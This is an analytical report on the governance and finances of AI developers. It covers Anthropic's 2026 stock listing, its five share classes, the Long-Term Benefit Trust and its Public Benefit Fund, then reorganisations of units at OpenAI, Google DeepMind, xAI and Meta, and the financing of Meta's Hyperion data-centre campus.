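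### The stock-market listing

Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* later reported a plan to give the founders extra votes, which Anthropic's leaders had never had. Its sources said the votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked its shareholders in September to approve the plan, which borrowed heavily from Palantir's structure.

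The public prospectus followed on 26 October. Anthropic amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results and on 10 November to set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the company then set the price at $83 and increased the number of shares from 825 million to about 980 million. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

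Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the offer price. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* reported that the stock is non-voting. Anthropic could therefore raise money from its suppliers without letting them elect directors. They can still influence the company through their contracts, because Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

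### Five classes of shares

The prospectus divides Anthropic's stock into five classes.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Full |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
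| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake on the market, the buyers could vote, but they would share the same 49.9 percent with everyone else, because new Class A shares do not dilute Class F. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the founders' votes to the trust's powers as if they were percentages of one total. The founders' share decides general questions, while the trust's applies only to certain board seats.

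Anthropic justified the founders' extra votes in its prospectus by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times reported. But founders of companies without a safety mission seek extra votes too. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The extra votes are therefore weak evidence of concern for safety. Anthropic's arrangement differs from most because seven people share the votes and a separate trust elects directors.

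### Who decides

Suppose all the outside shareholders want Anthropic to release its models faster and propose their own board candidates. They have no vote on the Class T directors. The Class A and Class F shares vote together on the other directors. Even if every Class A share supports the outsiders' candidate, the founders' candidate wins by 50.1 percent to 49.9 percent.

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four of the seven can direct the entire 50.1 percent. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A candidate with 60 percent of the Class A votes would then receive 60 percent of the Class F votes and win. Outside shareholders can therefore decide an election only when no four founders agree.

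The board has to approve a merger before the shareholders vote on it, so directors from the trust could reject it in the board vote and the founders could reject it in the shareholder vote. The trust also gets advance notice of certain actions, which loops says include transferring most of the company's shares or a sufficiently capable model.

The PBC form lets directors refuse a high takeover offer for the public's sake. Twitter's directors lacked that freedom when Elon Musk offered to buy the company, according to Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Gadinis says Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he would be a bad owner.

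### The seventh director

According to The Straits Times, the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, while the founders and Class A shareholders elect Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a third person. The Associated Press reports that the trust elects only three directors on its own and nominates a fourth, who cannot join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control this committee.

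This condition would matter if the trustees wanted a new chief executive. NDTV Profit points out that they can't dismiss Amodei themselves, so they would need directors willing to do it. They could replace three directors at will, but a majority on a full board takes four votes. If the fourth director supported Amodei, the trustees would need the committee's consent to replace that director. Gadinis concludes that the trust has limited power to hold the company to its mission. The founders' power is also limited, since they can fill the seventh seat with their own candidate only if the trust nominates that person.

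Stock-exchange rules help explain the founders' influence. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the trust can elect most of the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Controlled companies can opt out of some requirements for independent directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic plans to do so for its nominating committee, while its audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors. The trust's power over the board thus allows insiders to sit on the nominating committee, which can block the trust's choice for the deciding seat.

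Letting the two sides agree on one director makes it harder to dismiss a chief executive suddenly. A trust that could replace the whole majority overnight might repeat OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, a risk that Anthropic's investors and customers were asking about at the time. Israel assured them that it could not happen at Anthropic. But the arrangement also makes it harder to remove a chief executive who is ignoring a danger.

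### Overruling the trust

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. It added that because Anthropic had not published the details, outsiders had no proof that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) described an academic paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but raised the same problem, that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

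According to loops, the certificate in force before the listing contained no power to dissolve the trust. Shareholders could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have limited whom the trust could elect.

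The founders' new share means that investors, who could once use a supermajority rule to threaten the trust, would now need the founders' support to do so. If overruling the trust takes two-thirds of the general vote, outside shareholders can't do it alone, because they have at most 49.9 percent. The founders start with 50.1 percent and need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the Class A votes. They own many Class A shares themselves.

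Mowshowitz read the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. This would explain why employees have their own class of stock with votes on only a few subjects. The founders would also not need outside investors' support to overrule the trust, so it would be better protected from investors than from the people who run the company.

Employees might be an effective check on the founders because some joined for Anthropic's focus on safety, but they also have money at stake. Class E shares pay nothing, yet the company has issued options and stock units that could become about 2.8 billion more shares, based on figures in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). Companies mostly give such awards to staff. At OpenAI in 2023, employees with valuable shares joined Microsoft and other investors in pressing the board to bring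 Altman back. Anthropic's staff could similarly side with the founders if the trust's decisions threatened the share price.

### When founders sell or leave

A founder can sell or give away all but 2 percent of the stock they held at the listing and keep voting in Founder LLC, according to a Barron's article in Mint. Financial Express lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven founders together, including some options and stock units. Two percent of that is 34 million shares, or about 0.2 percent of the company. In principle, the founders could still cast 50.1 percent of the votes with that stake.

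The founders have made a nonbinding pledge to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares. Under an ordinary arrangement, they could lose control by donating so much, so the 2 percent rule removes one reason to keep the shares. It also makes their votes less dependent on their wealth. A founder with little stock left has less financial incentive to rush out a product, but also less to avoid a bad decision. Whether this makes founders better guardians depends on how much they care about the mission after giving away most of their shares.

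Each founder planned to sell 3,378,378 shares at the listing, worth about $280 million at the final price. Together, the seven founders' shares equal the 23,648,646 that the November amendment assigned to existing shareholders, so the founders were the only sellers under those terms. After the sale, each kept more than 98 percent of the holding that Financial Express lists.

A founder leaves Founder LLC if they quit Anthropic, die or sell too much stock, and the company can also remove a founder for "cause". The Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then decide mergers and elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. But the founders' votes would no longer be a buffer between the trust and outside investors.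 If shareholders still had a way to overrule the trust, it could be most vulnerable to them when it had the most power.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Before the listing, Anthropic put 846,840,960 Class N shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. These were worth about $70 billion at the offer price and make up just under 5 percent of the company, counting options and similar rights. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that the fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic and is meant to give the company more flexibility in pursuing its social mission.

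The fund may make large donations to nonprofits, give money directly to communities that lose work to automation, and support projects on other problems that arise from rapid technological change. It can't use its shares to support political contributions or lobbying, though this rule doesn't stop Anthropic from lobbying with its other money.

Each time Anthropic's value rises by 50 percent, the board may add up to another 2 percent of the company to the fund. The figures below show how the fund would grow if the starting value were $1 trillion and the board always added the full amount. They are based on a starting stake of 5 percent and exclude donations and new shares issued for other reasons.

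| Value of Anthropic | Fund's stake | Value of the stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | 5% | $50 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 7% | $105 billion |
| $2.25 trillion | 9% | $203 billion |
| $3.375 trillion | 11% | $371 billion |

Without any additions, the original 5 percent would be worth $169 billion in the last row. The other $202 billion would come from additions the board chose to make, at the expense of Anthropic's other shareholders. The board could choose to add nothing, whereas OpenAI's foundation has a right to more shares if the price rises far enough.

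The fund is much less independent than the OpenAI Foundation. It has no power over Anthropic, its shares carry no ordinary votes, and it belongs to the company whose effects on society it is supposed to address. Outsiders will therefore learn more from what the fund pays out than from its legal form. Until it sells or gives away shares, the wealth stays within Anthropic's group. Anthropic's ownership does have one advantage for the mission, which is that the same board can coordinate the fund's spending with what Anthropic's researchers learn about AI's effects on jobs.

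### Measuring public benefit

Anthropic's directors must balance profit against a purpose that is hard to measure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when public benefit is costly. She also worries that people in Silicon Valley are so convinced their work helps humanity that they might not ask how to measure the benefit. Investors can see Anthropic's revenue every quarter but not the accidents its caution prevented, so they face the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

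As an example of restraint, the prospectus says Anthropic has not built image or video generators, although they could be profitable, so that it can use its compute for research and safety. The decision is easier to verify than the motive, because the saved chips could also train better coding models or serve more customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quoted a broader promise from Amodei on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure.

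The share classes make that promise easier to keep if shareholders object, because shareholders cannot vote the founders out. They help less if the founders want to move faster. Gadinis thinks the disclosure rules for listed companies could be as powerful a check as Anthropic's own governance, because more people will ask questions and the company will want investors' trust. But investors mostly ask about things that affect the share price, which may not include dangers to the public.

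The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose a more direct remedy, which is to change company law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Its value would depend on its powers. OpenAI's committee can halt a model's release, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy and must act through the directors they elect.

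## Units that were nearly separated, merged or reabsorbed

AI developers seldom change their charters or share classes, but they often reorganize their units. Outsiders can then compare a unit's staff, chips and output before and after the change. OpenAI provides the most examples. Within about two years, it bought a device company, considered making it separate again, closed a video product and broke up its robotics team. Google, xAI and Meta have also merged or regrouped their AI units, for reasons that only partly match OpenAI's.

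### How OpenAI acquired a device business

OpenAI's device business began outside the company. Jony Ive, who designed the iPhone at Apple, had been working with OpenAI through his design studio, LoveFrom. In 2024 he and three colleagues founded a company called io. Altman and Ive (2025) wrote in *A letter from Sam & Jony* that their ambitions had "demanded an entirely new company". They also announced that io would merge with OpenAI so that io's staff could work more closely with OpenAI's research, engineering and product teams. They didn't explain what had changed in a year. One possible reason for the merger is that designers who have sketched a device alone still need to know what the AI model inside it will do before they can finish it.

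OpenAI paid $6.5 billion in stock for io, Jony Ive's hardware startup, according to Quartz. Engadget's *OpenAI and Jony Ive's startup seal the deal* reported that io's other three founders and about 50 more staff became OpenAI employees when the deal closed in July 2025. A year later the group had more than 400 people, according to *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Herrera, 2026). They still worked in io's original building, across San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters. Ive leads the project but is not an OpenAI employee, and his firm LoveFrom, which supplies the designs, remains independent. The merger therefore changed who owned io and who employed its engineers, but left much of its separation from OpenAI in place.

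Herrera argues that a device could keep people using OpenAI's models even though they are no longer clearly better than its competitors'. It would also stop another company, such as a phone maker, from cutting OpenAI off from its users. Owning the device business has drawbacks too. Apple has sued OpenAI for alleged theft of trade secrets, and the first product had not yet shipped. A separate company can sometimes contain the liability from a lawsuit like Apple's, but it would not protect OpenAI from claims about its own conduct.

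### The spin-off that OpenAI dropped

In late 2025, months after OpenAI absorbed io, Sam Altman discussed turning the company's devices and robotics divisions into separate companies, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026, citing unnamed sources. Each could have raised outside money and worked more independently, according to MT Newswires' summary of the report, *OpenAI Discussed Spinoff of Robotics, Consumer-Hardware Divisions* (2026). MT Newswires gives the prospect of consolidation as the reason OpenAI dropped the plan, whereas Quartz and UDN's *OpenAI分拆機器人與硬體部門遭否決！IPO前夕收斂支線項目* describe it as only part of the reason.

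The units already had a good deal of freedom. They reported directly to Altman, and some employees compared them to start-ups inside OpenAI. Legal separation would therefore have changed their funding and accounts more than their daily work.

OpenAI didn't give up enough control to keep the units out of its accounts, perhaps because it valued control of its future robots and devices more than better-looking financial results. Outside investors might also have refused to fund the units without OpenAI's continued support, but the reports don't show whether OpenAI ever approached any.

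A company can also show investors how its main business is doing without separating any units. UDN points out that Alphabet reports its search and YouTube results apart from long-term bets such as Waymo, its self-driving car company, and that Meta and Microsoft disclose separate results for virtual reality and gaming. OpenAI may yet adopt a holding company like Alphabet's, though no discussions were active, according to the Journal's subheading as reproduced in Ben's Bites' *Sources*. A holding company would make the losses from robots and devices easier to see, but they would still count toward the group's total.

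### Sora and the "side quests"

OpenAI's Sora team belonged to the research department even though it ran one of the company's best-known products. Sora generates video from written descriptions, and OpenAI released its second version with a standalone app on 30 September 2025. The app briefly topped Apple's App Store, but usage then stopped growing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy*, which draws on another Wall Street Journal report. It was one of many launches that year, an approach Altman compared to betting on a series of start-ups within OpenAI. Current and former employees described a lack of focus and said managers often moved compute between teams at short notice.

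In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company could not miss its moment "because we are distracted by side quests". OpenAI would concentrate on coding tools and business customers, where Anthropic was doing well. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* (2026) reported that Simo called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". OpenAI also planned to combine ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its web browser Atlas in one desktop application. Simo wrote in a memo that spreading the company across too many apps had slowed it down, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026).

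About a week later OpenAI announced it was ending the Sora app, and the product closed on 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026) reported that the company said it had to make trade-offs on products that used a lot of compute. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told CNBC that OpenAI was "facing a lack of compute". The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* cited an internal memo saying that Sora would not move into ChatGPT either, because OpenAI needed the chips more urgently elsewhere.

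Disney responded to Sora's closure by withdrawing from an agreement to license its characters and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, although no money had changed hands, according to Rahul M (2026), in *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?*. The Decoder thought the app's failure to keep growing was probably the decisive reason for the closure. This is compatible with the explanation that OpenAI was short of chips, because the shortage meant it had to cut something and weak demand made Sora an easy choice. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many chips the closure freed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it helped the remaining products.

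When OpenAI closed Sora, it moved the chips to its coding tools, which already sell. It assigned the researchers to world simulation, which means training models to predict how physical scenes change. OpenAI said this work would advance robotics, but it might not make money until much later.

In October 2026 OpenAI was discussing giving access to its video model Sora to a start-up that makes video tools for filmmakers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026), which cites The Information. The start-up's founders are Jeffrey Katzenberg, a former head of Disney's film studio, Bill Peebles, who led the Sora research at OpenAI, and Sujay Jaswa, formerly Dropbox's finance chief. OpenAI would receive a stake in the start-up if the talks succeed, according to Infobae's *Hollywood sería el próximo destino de Sora* (2026). It is unclear whether the start-up would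 get Sora's weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, but it could customise the model substantially. If the start-up also paid for its own chips, OpenAI could profit from video without using scarce compute to serve it.

### OpenAI's two robotics teams

OpenAI has disbanded a robotics team twice, for nearly opposite reasons. Its first team trained a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the best version succeeded about 20 to 60 percent of the time. OpenAI ended the work in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, later explained that AI methods worked well when data was plentiful, and robotics had too little. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021) reported that he added that a robotics company would probably have continued, but OpenAI's aim was artificial general intelligence.

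OpenAI began hiring a new robotics team in 2024. The company first planned to supply AI to robot makers rather than compete with them, according to a Forbes report summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Rebooting Its Robotics Team* (2024). One partner, the humanoid robot company Figure, left in February 2025 to develop its own AI. OpenAI then started work on its own humanoid robot. By spring 2026 it had a laboratory where about 100 staff trained robotic arms to do tasks such as folding laundry, City AM reported, citing Business Insider. Altman said the robotics team had grown out of the world simulation programme that took in the Sora researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*.

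At the end of October 2026, Altman was still saying that OpenAI would use the robots to build data centres (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it had broken up the robotics team. The researchers joined the main research group under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and the applied robotics and hardware teams moved to the Applied organisation under Greg Brockman (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). It is unclear whether "hardware" here includes Ive's device group or only the people who build robots.

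OpenAI said the change would speed up its work on robots. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build robot control on models like Sora, but they then found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI apparently no longer saw robotics as a special problem. On this view, controlling a robot is another use of a general model, like writing software or legal documents.

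An Nvidia study offers some independent evidence for the technical claim. In simulated tasks, an agent built on Astra handled objects successfully 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best specialised robotics model in the ranking, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026). But a simulation leaves out many of the difficulties of a real factory. Shi noted that large language models respond slowly and run on distant servers, so a robot that depends on one needs a constant connection. He still sees a place for small models that run on the robot itself. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs a robotics company, argued that specialised firms have an advantage over the AI labs because they already have robots working and collecting data in real places.

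Even if OpenAI is right about the models, it could have kept the team separate and let it use Astra as a customer does. Joining the main research group is more useful if roboticists want to influence how OpenAI trains its next general model, for example by adding robot data. That would be hard to arrange from outside the group, because the same model also has to serve programmers and office workers.

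Another reason is financial. Shao reports that OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from operations in its most recent quarter, while it was trying to close a funding round and preparing for a possible stock-market listing in early 2027. Using a general model to control robots also saves the cost of training a specialized one, so the technical and financial reasons could both be true.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

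Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in 2014. The founders spent years trying to regain some of their independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. The founders could threaten to leave, but they couldn't take DeepMind with them, because Google owned it and supplied its money and computing.

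Later that year Alphabet moved DeepMind's drug-discovery work into a separate company that it still controlled, Isomorphic Labs, and kept the general AI research inside Google.

Google had a second major AI group, Google Brain, whose researchers had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Brain and DeepMind trained large language models separately. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged the two groups as Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. Sundar Pichai said putting the talent in one team, backed by Google's computing resources, would speed up progress. The merged group's first large project was Gemini, which Google released that December.

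The merger ended duplicate work that had become expensive. Two groups can easily pursue different ideas when an experiment needs only a few chips, but two competing flagship models split the company's largest computing budget. A single group can put more chips behind one model, but it may abandon an approach that would have worked better. No one can tell from Google's later results what the separate groups would have achieved, especially as Google also greatly increased its spending on AI.

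Google DeepMind moved closer to products after the merger. In October 2024 it took over the team that develops the Gemini app, which put the people who trained the model in the same unit as those who built its main consumer product. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the group had also added layers of review before publishing research and could hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important.

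The merger probably wasn't the main cause of the new secrecy. In February 2023, two months before the merger, Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that Google would share papers only after it had turned the work into products, according to a Washington Post report from that May. Competition with OpenAI better explains both the merger and the secrecy, because it gave Google a reason to pool its researchers and to stop helping competitors with its results.

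### xAI's journey into SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. It had given up that status by May 2024, according to state records that CNBC reported in August 2025. Musk had meanwhile sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. xAI had no foundation or trust with the power to object, so its owners could drop its public purpose when they chose. The change is weak evidence about xAI's safety work, because a company's legal status doesn't determine how seriously it takes safety.

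In March 2025 xAI merged with X, formerly Twitter, in an exchange of shares that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debt. Musk controlled both companies, so no independent buyer tested those prices. He said the merger would combine their data, models, computing, distribution and staff. But xAI had already trained its Grok model on X's posts and offered it to X's users. The merger made xAI's access to those posts and users permanent, and gave X's investors a share in a faster-growing business.

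SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Reuters had reported talks about the merger ahead of a planned listing, according to The Decoder. Musk argued that AI would eventually need solar-powered data centres in orbit, which SpaceX could launch. The immediate benefit to xAI was access to a larger company's money when its need for chips was growing quickly.

SpaceX listed with xAI inside it four months after the two combined, and its shareholders now fund AI whether or not they want to. Altman had considered moving costly and uncertain units out of OpenAI before a listing. Investors who want exposure to AI may welcome such units, while those who want predictable profits may not. A planned listing therefore gives a company a reason to reconsider which units it includes, but does not determine whether it adds or removes them.

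### Meta's reorganisations

Meta set up a research laboratory, later known as FAIR, in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. FAIR published much of its work and worked somewhat separately from Meta's product teams. In 2023 Meta created a separate generative AI group, which built products and took over development of the Llama models. Research and products thus had different managers, though both needed large models and many of the same chips.

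In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg brought FAIR and the product groups together in Meta Superintelligence Labs. He hired Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, to lead it. Meta also paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale but left it as a separate company. Scale served several of Meta's competitors, and full ownership by Meta would have made them harder to keep as customers. Even with Meta holding only a minority stake, Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with Scale soon afterwards.

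In August 2025 Meta divided the new organisation into four groups, one to train the largest models and the others for long-term research (FAIR), products, and infrastructure. In October it cut about 600 jobs, all from the last three groups. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. LeCun left at the end of the year to found his own company. Zuckerberg has also formed an applied AI engineering organisation, according to a brief item in Feedbagel's *OpenAI reorganizes product teams under Greg Brockman to focus on AI agents*.

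The cuts are better evidence of Meta's priorities than the name of the new organisation. FAIR remained, but it lost staff while the group working on the next flagship model was still hiring. Meta was also spending more on chips and on salaries for a few sought-after researchers, so a general need to save money doesn't explain the cuts well.

### Whether shared models and chips hold units together

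One explanation for these cases is that units tend to merge when they depend on the same general model and compete for the same chips. Units that offer services or specialised products should be easier to separate because they can buy access to a finished model or develop their own technology.

| Unit | Before | After | Fit with the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's robotics team | Separate team that expected to build on Sora-type models | Divided between research and Applied, using general models | Good |
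| OpenAI's devices | Separate company, io | Inside OpenAI, in its own building | Weak |
| Sora | App run by a team within research | Closed; a film start-up may use the model | Good on chips |
| DeepMind and Google Brain | Two groups that trained separate language models | One group that trains Gemini | Good |
| xAI | Independent company | Merged with X, then acquired by SpaceX | Partial for X, weak for SpaceX |
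| Meta's FAIR | Research laboratory apart from product teams | One of several groups in Superintelligence Labs | Mixed |

Robotics is the most informative case because OpenAI's plans for the unit changed after its technical views did. Altman considered a separate company while his researchers expected robots to need a special kind of model. OpenAI moved the researchers into the main group after it decided that general models would be enough. But the first decision came from a concern about accounts. OpenAI explained the second only after making it, and a company that wanted to save money could have given the same explanation.

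OpenAI bought a separate device company and kept it, even though devices need factories, suppliers and industrial designers, which should make them a natural candidate for separation. A licence might not have been enough, because Ive's team needs to know about future models before it settles a design, and OpenAI needs the finished device to favour its own models. Grossman and Hart's theory would predict common ownership if a contract couldn't settle these questions. An explanation of why labs keep some units therefore has to include dependence on future models as well as current ones.

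OpenAI made the Deployment Company a separate subsidiary even though it uses OpenAI's general models every day. Its engineers install models that OpenAI has already trained, so they don't compete directly for the chips used in training runs. Although many companies can use a finished model at once, only a few teams can decide what goes into the next one, and the pressure to work in a single organisation seems strongest for those teams.

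xAI's absorption into SpaceX is the clearest exception. Rockets and chatbots share neither a model nor, for now, many chips. Hansmann and Kraakman's theory would favour keeping such different businesses apart. Musk's control of both companies and xAI's need for capital explain the merger better.

### Cost, listing plans and control

If OpenAI mainly wanted to save money, we would expect it to have cut its most expensive projects with little revenue. Ending Sora fits that explanation, but the device group grew from about 50 people to more than 400 before selling anything. The robotics decision will be easier to judge once budgets or job listings show whether OpenAI still employs as many roboticists and gives them as much compute. Altman has said he wants to demonstrate a humanoid robot in 2027. If OpenAI cancelled that demonstration and its robotics staff shrank, that would suggest the reorganisation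 was mostly a cut.

Plans to go public should affect timing most. OpenAI dropped the spin-off and narrowed its products while it was preparing to go public and investors were paying more attention to its losses. If the listing was the main reason, OpenAI might return to the Alphabet model soon afterwards, when it no longer has to present a simple business to new investors. But a listing can't explain the reorganisations at Google and Meta, which had already been public for years.

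A founder's wish for control explains xAI's mergers well, since each one left Musk in charge of a larger group. It explains OpenAI less well, because Altman himself proposed giving robotics and devices more independence, and the later reorganisation put the robotics staff under Chen and Brockman instead of in a unit that reported directly to him. DeepMind's founders also wanted control, but they sought it through separation, which the parent company refused. Evidence of who proposed a change and who blocked it is therefore more useful than the final structure. For OpenAI's spin-off, the most useful record would be the terms it considered offering investors, especially how many votes it was willing to give up.

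If the technical explanation is right, and robots turn out to need small models that run on onboard computers, as Shi expects for some tasks, OpenAI should have reason to form a specialised robotics team again, even if its finances have improved and its listing is over.

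## Financing contracts for data-centre companies

AI developers reorganise teams partly because chips are scarce, but they often don't own the chips and buildings they use. A special-purpose vehicle may own them and rent them to the developer. Because its contracts specify who pays, for how long, and who bears the loss if demand for AI falls, they are more precise evidence of motive than most announcements.

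### How a vehicle works

The vehicle's owners first put in equity, which absorbs losses before the lenders' money does. The main owner is usually an investment firm, and the developer may hold a minority stake. The vehicle then borrows a much larger sum from banks or bondholders and uses it to build a data centre or buy chips. The developer, or a cloud company that serves it, signs a lease and pays rent. The vehicle pays its lenders out of the rent, and the owners keep what is left.

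Lenders are most exposed when the lease ends. If demand has fallen, the vehicle may have to sell the building for less than it owes. The owners lose their equity first, and the lenders bear the rest of the loss. A long lease protects lenders because the tenant must keep paying even if it no longer needs the space. If the lease is short, lenders want other protection, such as a promise from the tenant or a chip supplier to make up any fall in value.

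### Meta's Hyperion campus

Hyperion is a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced a joint venture in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80 percent of the campus and Meta owns 20 percent. The owners agreed to share development costs of about $27 billion in the same proportions. That budget covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not chips. Meta contributed the land and unfinished buildings, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

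Blue Owl's side raised most of its money through a company called Beignet Investor, which issued $27.3 billion of bonds, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. The bonds mature in May 2049, according to CreditSights' *Convergence or Collision*, and pay about 6.6 percent a year. The Information put the total debt and equity at nearly $30 billion, so equity was less than a tenth of the total. The bonds raised more than Blue Owl's share of the building costs, and part of the difference probably covers interest until Meta starts paying rent.

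Meta starts paying rent in 2029. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) put its initial commitment at about $12.31 billion. Each lease runs for four years, and Meta can renew it for up to 20 years in total. Leases on data centres of this size typically run for at least ten years, according to the property news site Bisnow.

The rent from the first leases is too low to repay the bonds. Rent averages about $3.1 billion a year and interest about $1.8 billion, which would leave $5.1 billion over four years to repay $27.3 billion of debt, even if the venture had no other costs. The bondholders therefore depend on Meta renewing the leases or on the campus keeping its value.

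Meta reduces that risk with a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and certain other conditions are met, it pays any shortfall between the campus's market value and an agreed threshold. The threshold starts at about $28 billion and declines over time.

| Value of the campus | Meta pays | Value plus payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $30 billion | Nothing | $30 billion |
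| $20 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| $8 billion | $17 billion | $25 billion |

Meta would therefore bear most of the loss from a collapse in demand. Blue Owl's investors and the bondholders bear the risk that the threshold falls faster than the debt, that the conditions for payment aren't met, that the campus loses value after the guarantee ends, or that Meta can't pay.

Meta put its maximum exposure at $45.99 billion at the end of March 2026. This includes its investment so far, its remaining share of the building costs, the first leases and the full guarantee. Meta would owe the full guarantee only if the campus became worthless.

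The campus is still under construction, and Meta enlarged the project in July 2026, raising its planned investment to more than $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*). That month Meta (2026) also announced a similar venture with the investment firm BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas. The buildings will cost about $14 billion, and BlackRock's funds will own 80 percent, paid for partly with $12.5 billion of debt. Meta again has four-year leases and gives a guarantee, this time with a threshold of about $13 billion. The venture expects to open the first capacity in 2028.

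### The dispute over who controls Hyperion

Meta leaves the Hyperion venture's debt out of its own accounts. The venture is a variable interest entity, which Meta must consolidate only if Meta both has financial exposure to the venture and directs its most important activities. Meta clearly has the exposure, so the dispute is about who directs those activities. Meta argues that the most important one is remarketing, which means finding other tenants or buyers for the campus, and that it does not control those decisions.

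Critics argue that Meta controls the venture in practice, even though it owns only a fifth of it. Meta manages the construction and the property, and it has leased the whole campus. According to a Wall Street Journal analysis summarised in TecnoAndroid's *Hyperion*, it also bears the risk of delays and unexpected building costs.

Remarketing matters more if Meta is likely to leave. If Meta stays for 20 years, nobody has to find another tenant, and construction and maintenance matter more. But as IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) explains, a company must record the rent for a renewal once it is "reasonably certain" to renew, and a guarantee once a payment is "probable". Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee, and its $12.31 billion commitment covers only the first four years. These positions are consistent if Meta might leave and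 the campus would still be valuable without it.

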